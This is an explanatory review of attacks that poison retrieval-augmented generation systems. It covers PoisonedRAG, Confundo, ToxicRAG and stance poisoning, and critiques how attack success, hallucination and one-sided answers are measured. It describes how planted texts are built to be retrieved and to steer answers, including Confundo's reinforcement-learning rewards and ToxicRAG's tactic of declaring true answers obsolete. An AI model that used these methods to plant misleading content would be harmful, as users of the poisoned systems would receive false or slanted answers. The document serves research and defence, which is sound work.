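# Inducing hallucination and one-sided answers in retrieval-augmented systems through manipulated context

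## What it means to manipulate the text a model retrieves

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. AI search services that return a written answer with links work this way, as do many company help desks and research tools for lawyers and doctors. A language model working alone has no information from after its training data ends, and it sometimes produces unfounded statements. Fetching documents reduces both problems, and a document collection is far easier to update than a model.

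The method also gives whoever writes the documents some control over the answer. Someone who can add a page to a company's files, or publish one on the part of the web that a system searches, may be able to change the answers other people get. The system can then confidently state a falsehood, or present one side of a disputed question as if it were the whole dispute. A one-sided answer can result even when every document is true.

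### From document to answer

A RAG system works in two phases, which *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls ingestion and serving. Ingestion happens when a document enters the system. Software cuts the document into short pieces called chunks, so that no single entry holds too much, and then indexes each one. Developers tune the chunk length by trial; Hu and colleagues settled on 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a paragraph. An older kind of index records how often each word occurs. A newer kind stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Some systems use both. The indexed chunks make up the knowledge base.

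Serving begins with a question. The retriever, the component that does the searching, scores every chunk for similarity to the question and passes on the top few, typically between three and ten in experiments. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a text T for a question Q is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into embeddings and Sim measures how close the two embeddings are. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores. The system puts those texts and the question into one prompt, and the generator, which is the language model, writes the answer.

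The retrieval score does not depend on whether a passage is true, so a false passage on the right subject can outrank an accurate one whose wording differs from the query's. The generator receives only the highest-ranking chunks, so a knowledge base may hold a thousand accurate pages on a subject while the answer is based on chunks from five others.

### The two conditions

In the usual attack, the attacker can add documents and can do nothing else. Zou and colleagues mention editing Wikipedia, running a website and, for a private knowledge base, having an insider upload a file. From this starting point they derive two conditions that a planted text has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must rank the text among the top k. Under the generation condition, the text must then lead the generator to the answer that the attacker wants. For a single planted text the chance of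 success is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval).

The attack fails if the planted text has almost no chance of being retrieved, or almost no chance of producing the attacker's answer once retrieved. Zou and colleagues showed this with comparison attacks on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. When the planted text merely repeated the question, the retriever selected it every time, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 3% of questions. Text that the researchers optimised only to steer the generator never ranked among the top five retrieved results, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

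Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured both factors with a newer generator, GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions from the same set. Each question had one planted passage in a knowledge base of about 2.68 million passages, and the retriever passed ten passages to the model. A plainly written false passage reached the top ten for about 61.5% of questions, and an ordinary RAG system gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn observed over all questions. A passage from a purpose-built attack reached the top ten almost every time and succeeded on 83.0% of questions. With perfect retrieval, the plain passage would have succeeded on only about 52%. The remaining difference of about 30 points came from the attack passage's wording, which cast doubt on the sources that supported the correct answer.

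Both conditions are harder to meet in real systems than in many laboratory set-ups. Chunking can split a planted text, and users rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker expected. Hu and colleagues found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect for these two reasons.

### Four outcomes in one school district

Suppose an invented school district, Alder Valley, moved to a four-day week in August 2023. The knowledge base holds the school board's minutes, some newspaper articles and a page of advice for parents. One resident asks the system when the four-day week began, a question with one right answer. Another asks whether the four-day week is a good idea. Informed people disagree about that, because the shorter week may help a district recruit teachers while leaving parents to find childcare for the fifth day.

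| Outcome | Definition | In Alder Valley | Does the answer follow the retrieved text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hallucination | The generator produces something false or unsupported, with no attacker involved | The retrieved minutes give August 2023; the answer is August 2021 | Usually not |
| Factual-error attack | An attacker plants text to obtain one particular wrong answer, chosen in advance | The attacker wants August 2019 and plants a page with that date; the answer is August 2019 | Yes |
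| Hallucination induction | An attacker plants text so that something false or unsupported replaces the right answer, with no particular falsehood required | The attacker wants only to keep August 2023 out of the answer; the system may give another year, or deny that the change ever happened | Sometimes |
| Opinion manipulation | An attacker plants text to push answers on a contested question towards one side | The answer recommends the four-day week and leaves out the childcare problem | Yes, as a rule |

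The two attacks on the date differ in what counts as success. An attacker who wants the system to answer "August 2019" gains nothing if it answers "August 2020". Someone who wants residents to stop trusting the system, or to miss a deadline that depends on the date, would accept either answer.

An attacker can slant a model's answers without planting anything false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term stance poisoning for adding documents that are factually correct but strongly one-sided, which changes the mix of evidence that reaches the generator. If the question is whether a four-day school week is a good idea, the planted pages could report real savings on bus fuel and a real rise in applications for teaching posts, but leave out childcare and test results. A fact-checker could check every line and find nothing to correct. Because the question has no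 correct answer to check the output against, researchers have to measure the lean of many answers together.

An honest error, such as an outdated article, fits none of the four rows. Suppose a newspaper article from early 2022 announced that the new week would start that August, and the board later postponed it. A system that retrieves the article may answer "August 2022", even though nobody attacked it and the generator invented nothing. Korn uses plainly written false passages as a stand-in for errors of this sort because the two can look the same. A document is poisoned only if somebody wrote or edited it to change the answer, and that intent may not be evident from the text alone.

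### When the faithful answer is the wrong one

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* for a narrower definition of "hallucination" than the everyday one, which covers any false output from a language model. They use the word only for output that is inconsistent with the text in the model's prompt (an intrinsic hallucination) or with its training data (an extrinsic one). They treat correctness about the world as a separate property, factuality, which has to be checked against a source of truth outside the system.

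An answer can be true and still be a hallucination if it contradicts the supplied text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a simple example in which the text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year. A poisoned answer, by contrast, agrees with the retrieved text but is false, as when the Alder Valley system retrieves a planted page and answers "August 2019".

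By Bang and colleagues' definition, then, the system has not hallucinated. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes both false statements about the world and departures from the supplied text, so the planted date would count as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the narrower usage, which is more helpful for discussing poisoning because it separates faults in the generator from faults in the evidence. In an ordinary hallucination the generator has typically strayed from sound evidence, whereas in a successful factual-error attack it has followed bad evidence, as its developers designed it to follow whatever it retrieves. The name "hallucination induction" is therefore a little unfortunate, since some of the answers it covers are accurate reports of a planted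 falsehood.

A resident who doubts the date and clicks on the citation will find a page that confirms it. Many hallucination detectors compare an answer with its sources, and here the two will agree. Monitoring the model's output for signs of uncertainty does not reliably help either. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned higher average probability to the words of its answers when the retrieved text was poisoned than when it was clean. The poisoned answers also varied less over ten repeated runs.

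The problem is worse for contested questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the more closely a model follows the retrieved material, the more likely its answer is to reflect the balance of opinion in that material. An answer that accurately restates a one-sided set of documents can therefore earn a high faithfulness score despite its slant. Attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the attacker gets the intended output, does not capture the slant either, because it requires a specific wrong answer to look for.

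### PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues first circulated in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, is the best-known factual-error attack and the most common starting point for later work. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public datasets, whose knowledge bases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it. Each text had two parts, one to satisfy the retrieval condition and one the generation condition. In the main, black-box version, the attacker had no access to the retriever or the generator and could not even send them test questions.

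With Google's PaLM 2 as generator, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly on the three datasets before the attack. Afterwards, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in its responses to 97%, 99% and 91% of them. The black-box attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the researchers had not targeted, so an operator who spot-checked the system would probably not have noticed it.

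The relevant proportion is the planted texts' share of the retrieved texts, not of the whole collection. The latter, five in 2.7 million or about two in a million, helped make the result famous. The retriever in these experiments passed on five texts, and, as Korn notes, five planted texts can fill all five places. On Natural Questions they filled about 96% of the places. The generator therefore received almost no genuine evidence, and the experiment was closer to a test of whether a model will repeat what its documents contain than of how it handles a conflict between them.

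Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran PoisonedRAG against Llama-3-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, one of the attack's original test datasets. With five planted passages, 96 answers contained the attacker's target. With one, 60 did. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target or only mentioned it, the figure for one passage fell to 35, with nine more answers too unclear to classify. Text matching, which Zou and colleagues used to score their attack, also counts answers that mention the false claim in order to reject it. Zou and colleagues had found that their scoring was close to human judgement, for instance 97% against 98% for PaLM 2. These results are compatible because a model is unlikely to mention the false answer without endorsing it when planted text fills the prompt. Text matching becomes unreliable when the prompt also contains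 honest passages.

PoisonedRAG tested generators that are now several generations old, among them PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, under conditions that favoured the attacker, but newer models still have the same weakness. In Korn's tests, a later attack called CorruptRAG used one planted passage among ten to change 81.9% of the answers that an ordinary RAG system built on GPT-5-mini had previously got right. The same passage changed 24.4% in a design where the model writes code to search and compare around 2,600 passages, although Korn cannot tell how much of that resistance comes from the design and how much from the quantity of honest text. An attack's success rate means little without the number of planted texts, the number of places in the retrieved results they compete for and the way the researchers scored the answers.

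### Planted evidence and planted instructions

The planted texts described so far contain claims. In prompt injection, the attacker plants a command instead, such as an order to give a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection, since in both cases the attacker works through a resource that the system reads. Zou and colleagues treat the two as separate attacks, and on Natural Questions their planted claims succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 62% for planted commands. The distinction is useful because the defences differ. One defence on NIST's list is to filter instructions out of third-party text. Such a filter could remove an order to answer "August 2019", but it would leave a page that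 gives August 2019 as the date.

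## How induced falsehood and one-sidedness are measured

To report that an attack worked, researchers need a rule for which answers count as successes. If the attacker wants the Alder Valley system to answer "August 2019", searching the output for that date is nearly enough. The rule is harder to write when any falsehood would satisfy the attacker, and harder still when the question has no right answer. Research groups use different rules, and the same answer can succeed under one and fail under another, so success rates from two papers are often not comparable.

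### Text matching and word overlap

Attack success rates for factual errors usually rest on substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. Hu and colleagues use the same test as a training signal for their attack:

success = 1 if α ∈ y, otherwise 0,

where α is the attacker's chosen answer and y is the response. The test is cheap and always gives the same result for the same text.

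As Dahal and Xiong's results illustrate, substring matching counts some answers as successes even though they mention the false claim without endorsing it. It also misses some successes. For example, a response that gives the date as "08/2019" counts as a failure, although it is just as misleading. Very short targets produce more false matches, since "no" occurs inside "know" and "now". Hu and colleagues point out that a language model could judge the meaning instead, though the results would then depend on that judge's mistakes.

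Hallucination induction has no α to search for. A researcher can check that the right answer is missing, but "I could not find the date" also lacks the right answer and asserts nothing false. In training their attack, Hu and colleagues used low word overlap as a rough substitute:

success = 1 if ROUGE(y, α) ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0,

where α is now the right answer, the one the attacker wants to keep out. ROUGE is a family of scores, first designed for grading summaries, that run from 0 to 1 according to how much wording two texts share.

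This rule can miss false responses and count true ones as hallucinations. One version of ROUGE compares single words and takes the harmonic mean of two proportions, the share of the response found in the right answer and the share of the right answer found in the response, so the score is low if either proportion is low. Suppose the right answer is "The four-day week began in August 2023". The false response "The four-day week began in August 2019" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86, so it does not count as a hallucination. The true response "Pupils got their first Friday off when classes resumed in 2023" does count as one, because it shares only "in" and "2023" and scores 0.22. Refusals and irrelevant replies also score low.

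A crude signal does less harm in training, where it only has to push the attack in a useful direction, than in a published result. For their final figures, Hu and colleagues set two other requirements. The response must not contain the original correct answer, and an automatic detector called LettuceDetect must classify it as hallucinated. The first requirement may exclude very little. Many of the test questions ask how to do something, so a correct answer runs to several sentences, which another correct answer would rarely repeat word for word. If Hu and colleagues checked by text search, their final figures depend almost entirely on the detector.

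### Detectors trained on RAGTruth

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a model that reads the retrieved text, the question and the answer together. For each token of the answer, it estimates the probability that the retrieved text does not support that token. It flags tokens with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans, so a user can see which words are in doubt. The larger version has 396 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

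The detector was trained on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hand-marked responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. Each model carried out 2,965 tasks, for a total of 17,790 responses. The tasks were answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing businesses from structured data, and summarising news. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in every response. They agreed 91.8% of the time at the level of whole responses and 78.8% at the level of exact words.

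The annotators worked from four categories. A statement could conflict with the supplied text or be baseless, meaning that nothing in the text supports it, and either fault could be evident or subtle. All four categories refer to the supplied text and none to the world. Niu and colleagues accept the consequence openly: a statement that may well be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the passages do not mention, counts as a hallucination. They attach an extra tag to these cases so that other researchers can treat them differently. (The vocabulary in this area is a mess. Kovács and Recski call a failure to stick to the supplied text "extrinsic", while Bang and colleagues call a conflict with that text "intrinsic".)

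On RAGTruth's own test data, LettuceDetect has an F1 of 79.22%, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that it flags). The business descriptions, where F1 is 88.54%, raise this overall figure considerably. For question answering, the task in most poisoning experiments, F1 is 70.18%. About a third of the answers it flagged there had no hallucination according to the annotators (precision 65.93%), and it missed a quarter of those that did (recall 75.00%). It still did much better than a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 45.6% on the same task.

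These tools remain in use. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends LettuceDetect to Danish and Icelandic, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a new detector on RAGTruth. The second paper also uses a set of questions about car manuals, with human labels that again record whether an answer contains hallucinations given the retrieved text. Researchers adopted the practice of judging answers against the retrieved text to catch generators that stray from good documents, and it suits that purpose. Nobody planted anything in RAGTruth's passages, so the published accuracy figures do not show how well a detector works when the documents are bad.

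When the retrieved documents are bad, a detector's verdict depends on which text it receives. This is true even of a detector that makes no mistakes of its own, for example when planted pages giving the date as August 2019 fill all the retrieved results.

| Answer | True? | Verdict against the retrieved pages | Verdict against the board's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019, repeated from a planted page | No | Supported | Hallucinated |
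| August 2023, recalled from the model's training | Yes | Hallucinated | Supported |
| August 2021, invented by the model | No | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

When the detector checks answers against the retrieved pages, it passes the planted false date and flags the true one, as it was trained to do. Its verdicts match the facts when it checks against the minutes instead. If retrieval returns one planted page along with the minutes, the right verdict is even less clear, because each date is supported by one source and contradicted by the other, and RAGTruth's categories include no rule for that case.

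Hu and colleagues do not report whether they gave LettuceDetect the clean or the poisoned text. After poisoning, it classified more than 90% of answers as hallucinated, which suggests they used the clean text, since answers that repeat a planted claim would tend to pass a check against the poisoned text. If they did use the poisoned text, the figure would mean that the answers departed even from what was planted, which is a different effect with a different remedy. Researchers can always supply the clean text because they know what they planted, but the operator of a live system usually has only the retrieved pages.

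### Sentiment and stance

The simplest way to measure one-sidedness in answers to contested questions is to use a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative by its tone. Hu and colleagues used one to count negative answers to questions from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on both sides of public controversies. They trained their attack against a different sentiment tool, which makes it less likely that the attack had only learned the quirks of the classifier used to measure it.

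However, a text's tone does not determine its stance, which is its position on a particular proposition. A sentiment classifier is not given the proposition, so it measures only tone. Suppose a resident asks whether the four-day week is a good idea and the system replies, "The old five-day timetable was a disaster. It exhausted teachers, wasted fuel and drove good applicants away." Both sentences are negative, but the answer is in favour. If the resident had asked whether the district should return to five days, the same words would count as opposition.

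Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, call the distinction critical and measure the two properties with separate models. Even a classifier trained on stance can mislabel documents. Yang and colleagues describe a question about electronic voting machines for which two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. Their classifier labelled both documents as opposed because it detected the condemning language but failed to identify its target. Most of its errors confused support with opposition, and it identified neutral texts much more reliably.

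A large language model used as a judge can read the question and the answer together. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label each answer as for, neutral or against, coded +1, 0 and −1, and averaged the codes over a set of questions to get a stance score. With F answers for, N neutral and A against, the score is

s = (F − A) / (F + N + A).

If ten questions produce four answers in favor, three neutral, one against and two refusals, the score is (4 − 1)/8 = +0.375 when refusals are excluded. Counting the refusals as neutral lowers it to (4 − 1)/10 = +0.30.

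Yang and colleagues exclude refusals, answers blocked by a content filter, and answers whose label they could not parse. They argue that a refusal takes no position, and that coding it as 0 would move the score towards neutrality whenever a model became more reluctant to answer. A defence that made the system refuse every hard question would then appear to remove bias. But excluding refusals can also distort the score, because the questions a model refuses may not be typical. In the ten-question example, the score would be +0.10 if both refusals were counted as opposition and +0.50 if both were counted as support. In their main defence experiment, Yang and colleagues assigned each refusal to each of the three positions in turn, and the direction of the result did not change. Exclusions removed five or fewer of the 210 answers for most generators, but as many as 18 for Google's Gemma-4-31B.

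An average stance score of 0 can come from ten balanced answers or from five glowing endorsements and five flat rejections. The sign depends on how each question is phrased, so a positive average over many topics means a lean towards "yes", which need not match any political direction. The average also does not measure omissions, so two systems can have almost the same score while one leaves out noticeably more of the debate. When Yang and colleagues changed the document selection and prompt of an unpoisoned system, the stance score barely moved, from +0.043 to +0.033, but a separate rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 3.995 to 4.505 out of 5.

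There is little evidence that the judge is accurate. GPT-5-mini's labels matched the reference labels on 45 of 50 answers, but a model had drafted those reference labels before an author reviewed them, and all 50 answers came from unpoisoned runs. Poisoned answers may be harder to label, for instance if they surround a recommendation with balanced language. Gong and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and justified the choice by the model's size.

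Gong and colleagues also score the labels differently, coding opposition as 0, neutrality as 1 and support as 2. They then take the absolute difference between the answers before and after the attack, which discards the direction of the change. If an attack meant to create support moved five answers from neutrality to support and five from neutrality to opposition, the average variation would be 1.0, a very large effect on this scale, although the attacker had gained nothing overall.

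Three labels do not show how strongly an answer takes a side. "The district should adopt the four-day week" and "The four-day week is probably worth trying if the district can arrange childcare" both count as +1. A seven-point scale, from strongly against to strongly for, can separate them. Gong and colleagues used one to record the views of people who had consulted a poisoned or a clean system, then rescaled the replies to 0–1, making each step about 0.17. However, two raters who agree that an answer is supportive may still disagree about whether to rate it 5 or 6, and averaging the ratings assumes that every step is the same size.

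### The polarization score

Asking people or a large model to rate every passage in a big collection is slow and expensive. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, propose a score that needs only embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrievers already use to represent meaning. They start with a handful of passages on one question that take different positions. They compute the embedding of each and find the direction in which the embeddings differ most from one another. Statisticians call this direction the first principal component. Formally, it is the vector u of length 1 that maximises the variance of u·E(d) over the starting passages, where E(d) is the embedding of passage d. The polarization score of any passage is its position along that direction:

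PS(d) = u·E(d).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If u = (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78, and a passage at (−0.4, 0.2) scores −0.32 + 0.12 = −0.20. The first lies well towards one end of the axis and the second towards the other. The calculation can't determine which end means "for", because −u satisfies the definition as well as u does, so somebody has to read a few passages to find out.

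Wu and Saxena reason that the starting passages share a topic, so stance should account for most of the remaining variation. This might not hold in Alder Valley, where supporters of the four-day week tend to write about fuel bills and recruitment, and opponents about childcare. The axis could then partly measure whether a passage is about money or families, and a neutral report on the fuel budget would score as support. A single axis also doesn't suit a debate with three sides, such as one between four long days, five short ones and a year-round calendar. Wu and Saxena hold that most open-ended debates come down to support and opposition, which is plausible for questions of the form "Should we do X?" but less so for others.

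They also prove that the difference between two passages' scores can never exceed the distance between their embeddings. They present this as a virtue, since similar passages get similar scores, but it is also a drawback. If an encoder places "the trial helped pupils" close to "the trial hardly helped pupils", the two must get similar polarization scores.

To validate the polarization score, Wu and Saxena took 350 passages covering 50 questions and had GPT-5.2 rate each on a seven-point scale. The ratings and the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is a strong result for a method that uses no stance labels, but it compares one model's measure with another model's judgement. If both treated harsh language as opposition, the shared error would raise the correlation. For evidence from human annotators, Wu and Saxena rely on a separate study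 by Gong and colleagues, which they say had already checked this style of rating against human judgements.

Rank correlation also measures only whether passages come in the right order, not how far apart their scores are. The attack results are averages and differences of scores, so they depend on those gaps. The test used passages, but Wu and Saxena also apply the score to generated answers. Their attack uses the polarization score to choose which passages to plant, and their defence, BiasDef, uses it to filter passages out. A change in the score therefore shows only that the answers moved along the axis the attack targets. Stance labels from an independent judge on the same answers would show whether a reader would notice the change.

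### What counts as an unmanipulated answer

Every measure of opinion manipulation needs a starting point. Wu and Saxena take the answer that the same system gave before the attack, and define the bias in a response as

B = PS(answer after the attack) − PS(answer before the attack).

They deliberately leave out any outside standard of neutrality, so nobody has to agree on what a neutral answer to a political question would be. In their view, the harm is that an outsider has covertly changed the mix of views, in either direction. Yang and colleagues also look at the change, but judge their defence mainly by how close it brings the stance score to 0.

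These two starting points can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the local newspaper backed the four-day week, so the Alder Valley archive holds eight articles in favour and two against, and the system recommends the change. Someone then secretly adds six articles against it, and the answers become even-handed. This is a successful manipulation if measured from the earlier answer, but an improvement if measured from 0. Wu and Saxena's definition captures tampering well, but it counts any slant the archive already had as zero.

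Measuring bias from 0 is misleading when the evidence favours one side. In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, the question is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The unattacked answer describes a safety record established through trials and years of monitoring. The manipulated answer calls the vaccine generally safe, then dwells on the concerns of some experts. A judge might well code the first answer as +1 and the second as 0, which would count the attack as making the system more balanced even though it moved the answer further from the evidence. Yang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions on which both sides have genuine arguments. Their unpoisoned system scored +0.043, so measuring from that score gives nearly the same result as measuring from 0. However, an average near 0 can still hide leans in opposite directions on individual questions, and the average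 for another set of questions might not be near 0.

A model may also favor one side before it reads any documents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when a model's own tendency agrees with the planted documents, the answer reflects both. The two are hard to separate in their results for Gemma-4-31B. Supportive documents brought its stance score to +0.318, in line with the other three models in that comparison, but opposing documents brought it only to −0.095, while the others fell to between −0.314 and −0.424. Gemma may have leaned towards "yes" from the start, or it may have given opposing documents less weight. The unpoisoned score of +0.043 can't be used to tell which, because it came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testing each model with no documents, with clean documents and with poisoned documents would separate the model's own lean from the effects of the archive and the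 attack.

Answers also vary when there is no attack. Gong and colleagues measured this variation and found an average difference of about 0.24 on their scale from 0 to 2, which they subtract from the variation they see under attack. The correction is sensible but approximate, because random variation can cancel part of a real shift as well as add to it. Comparing the full spread of repeated answers before and after the attack would avoid this problem but require many more runs.

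An auditor of a live service may have no earlier answer to compare with, because nobody saved one before the planted pages appeared. The auditor then has to apply an outside standard, either equal space for both sides or space in proportion to the evidence. The two standards might lead to similar answers about the four-day week, but they would lead to different answers about the vaccine.

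## Laboratory experiments that make systems state falsehoods

A model often has no knowledge from training that contradicts a planted falsehood. No language model learned in training when Alder Valley's four-day week began, so if the only retrieved page on the subject gives August 2019, the model has nothing to compare that date with. The attacker's task is harder when the model learned the right answer in training, as it would have for the capital of Poland. Researchers call a disagreement between such an answer and the text in the prompt a context-memory conflict. They can study these conflicts without a retriever by putting a false statement before the question and recording which answer the model gives.

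### Why a false passage can override what a model has learned

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran this test on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each false statement replaced the correct name with another of the same kind, such as the wrong director for a film. After one such sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, these three models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so often there was no correct answer for it to displace. Even on the third of the questions whose subjects had the most-read Wikipedia pages, all three gave the false answer at least 97% of the time.

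However, the models could still give their own answers. Jeripity Venkata repeated the test on 100 questions, this time telling the models that the document might contain errors and that they should answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. The open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still gave it 51% and 71% of the time. So the three commercial models follow supplied text largely by default, and an instruction can change that. The instruction is not much use as a general remedy, since people build RAG systems to answer questions that the model can't answer from memory.

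Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) ran a similar test in *Task Matters*, also telling the model to rely on its own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 did much worse. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

Plausibility probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata drew the false names at random, and one sentence named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. In one example, a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, while the passage attributes them to the planet's gravity. An attacker would also choose something believable, so this condition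 is closer to real poisoning. But a model that switches to a second acceptable answer has not necessarily said anything false. The fall to 33.7% shows that the model disregarded its instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would state an outright error.

How often a model follows false text also depends on how the passage and the question are phrased. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated a 2023 experiment on national capitals with 31 open models. When they expanded a bare false statement into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, every model followed it more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the form of the question could matter more than size. In Qwen3-14B, one change of phrasing shifted reliance on memory by 95 points. A success rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold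 for another.

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without any false statement, and some of the smaller ones could not name the author of any book in the test set. When these models repeat a false author, the false statement has not replaced a correct answer they would otherwise have given.

Retrieval usually returns a mixture of passages. In an early study of this situation, *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models of the time one adversarial passage along with a growing number of ordinary passages from the knowledge base. The extra passages barely improved the answers, but passages the researchers wrote to support the right answer did help. One of their examples suggests why. The question asks how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, and the correct answer is 23.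 The best genuine match is a note about audience ratings that gives no episode count, while the planted passage gives 24. The only answer in the two passages is therefore the wrong one, and adding more notes about ratings would not supply the right one.

### How Confundo learns to write planted text

The authors of earlier attacks mostly designed each one by hand for a single purpose. Hu and colleagues took a different approach in Confundo, which they published in February 2026. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, to write the planted texts. The training used reinforcement learning. The model writes several candidate texts for a question, a program scores each one in a simulated RAG system, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that texts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to supply examples of successful poison. The score is a sum of four rewards:

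R = R_ret + R_gen + R_lex + R_ppl.

The retrieval reward, R_ret, is higher when the planted text shares more words with the question and has a similar embedding. An attacker would not know which retriever the target uses, so the embedding part is an average over three stand-ins. For R_gen, a stand-in generator answers the question using the planted text. The text earns this reward if the answer meets the attacker's goal, which can be a chosen wrong answer, a negative opinion or a hallucination. For R_lex, the program repeats both checks with reworded versions of the question. The fluency reward, R_ppl, penalises text that another language model finds hard to predict, because operators can easily filter out garbled text.

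To account for chunking without a separate reward, the training program cuts the planted text in two at a random point, scores both pieces and keeps the better score. This teaches the model to write text that still works when only one piece survives intact. The finished texts averaged about 31 words in the main comparison, and Hu and colleagues planted one per question. The attacker never queries the target system.

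### Wrong answers after chunking and rewording

Hu and colleagues first tested Confundo as a factual-error attack. On questions about the Harry Potter books, worded exactly as the attacker expected, it made a system built on Llama3-8b give the chosen wrong answer 88% of the time. AuthChain, the strongest of the four earlier attacks they tested, succeeded 54% of the time on the same questions. When the researchers reworded the questions, Confundo's success rate fell by only 7%, while the rates of the earlier attacks fell by 40% to 50%. Without the training that prepares it for realistic pipelines, Confundo succeeded on 59% of questions, which suggests that this training accounts for much of its lead.

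The number of planted texts may account for some of the rest. PoisonedRAG normally plants five per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited it to one, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on four small models was between 22% and 46%, even though the test did not depend on splitting up the documents. An older attack can therefore look weak in a comparison because it was allowed fewer planted texts than it normally uses.

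Lu and colleagues' own attack, ToxicRAG, also plants one document per question, and it succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions. The document acknowledges the accepted answer, then describes invented events that have supposedly made it obsolete and the false answer correct. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time and the restricted PoisonedRAG 32%. Yet a planted document ranked first for only 47% of questions under ToxicRAG, compared with 90% under PoisonedRAG, so a high rank evidently isn't enough for an attack to succeed. This agrees with Korn's finding that an attack passage is much more effective when its wording casts doubt on honest sources.

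But ToxicRAG's highest figures come from a very artificial collection. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the collection was planted. The MS MARCO collection was larger, with 9,139 genuine passages. There, at least one planted document reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The attack seems to have worked on almost every question for which a planted document was retrieved, so it probably failed on the others because genuine passages outranked the planted ones, not because the models rejected false claims.

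Confundo did about as well against larger generators, with a success rate between 86% and 92% across the models Hu and colleagues tried, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of questions may have helped. One asks which school house now has the ball in a Quidditch match. Nobody could answer that without knowing the scene, so a large model's better memory would help little. The result shows that a capable model will repeat a planted claim about something it can't know, but it is weaker evidence that such a model will repeat claims that contradict well-known facts.

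Another of Confundo's results suggests that the scoring slightly overcounts successes. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for changing the answer, the retriever selected the planted text for only 5% of questions, but the attack counted as successful on 9% with Qwen3-8b. At least some of those successes must have had a cause other than the planted text, such as an ordinary mistake by the model or an accidental text match. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters for a result of 88%, but it would for a result of 10%.

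### The hallucination test

Hu and colleagues tested hallucination induction on questions from RAGTruth. Adding Confundo's texts to the knowledge base raised the share of answers that counted as hallucinated from 6% to 98% for a system built on Qwen3-8b, and from 2% to 95% for one built on Llama3-8b.

False alarms on ordinary answers can't explain these very large changes, because the same detector and rule classified nearly all the answers as sound before the attack. The planted texts clearly stopped both systems from answering normally, but it is much less clear that they made the systems state convincing falsehoods.

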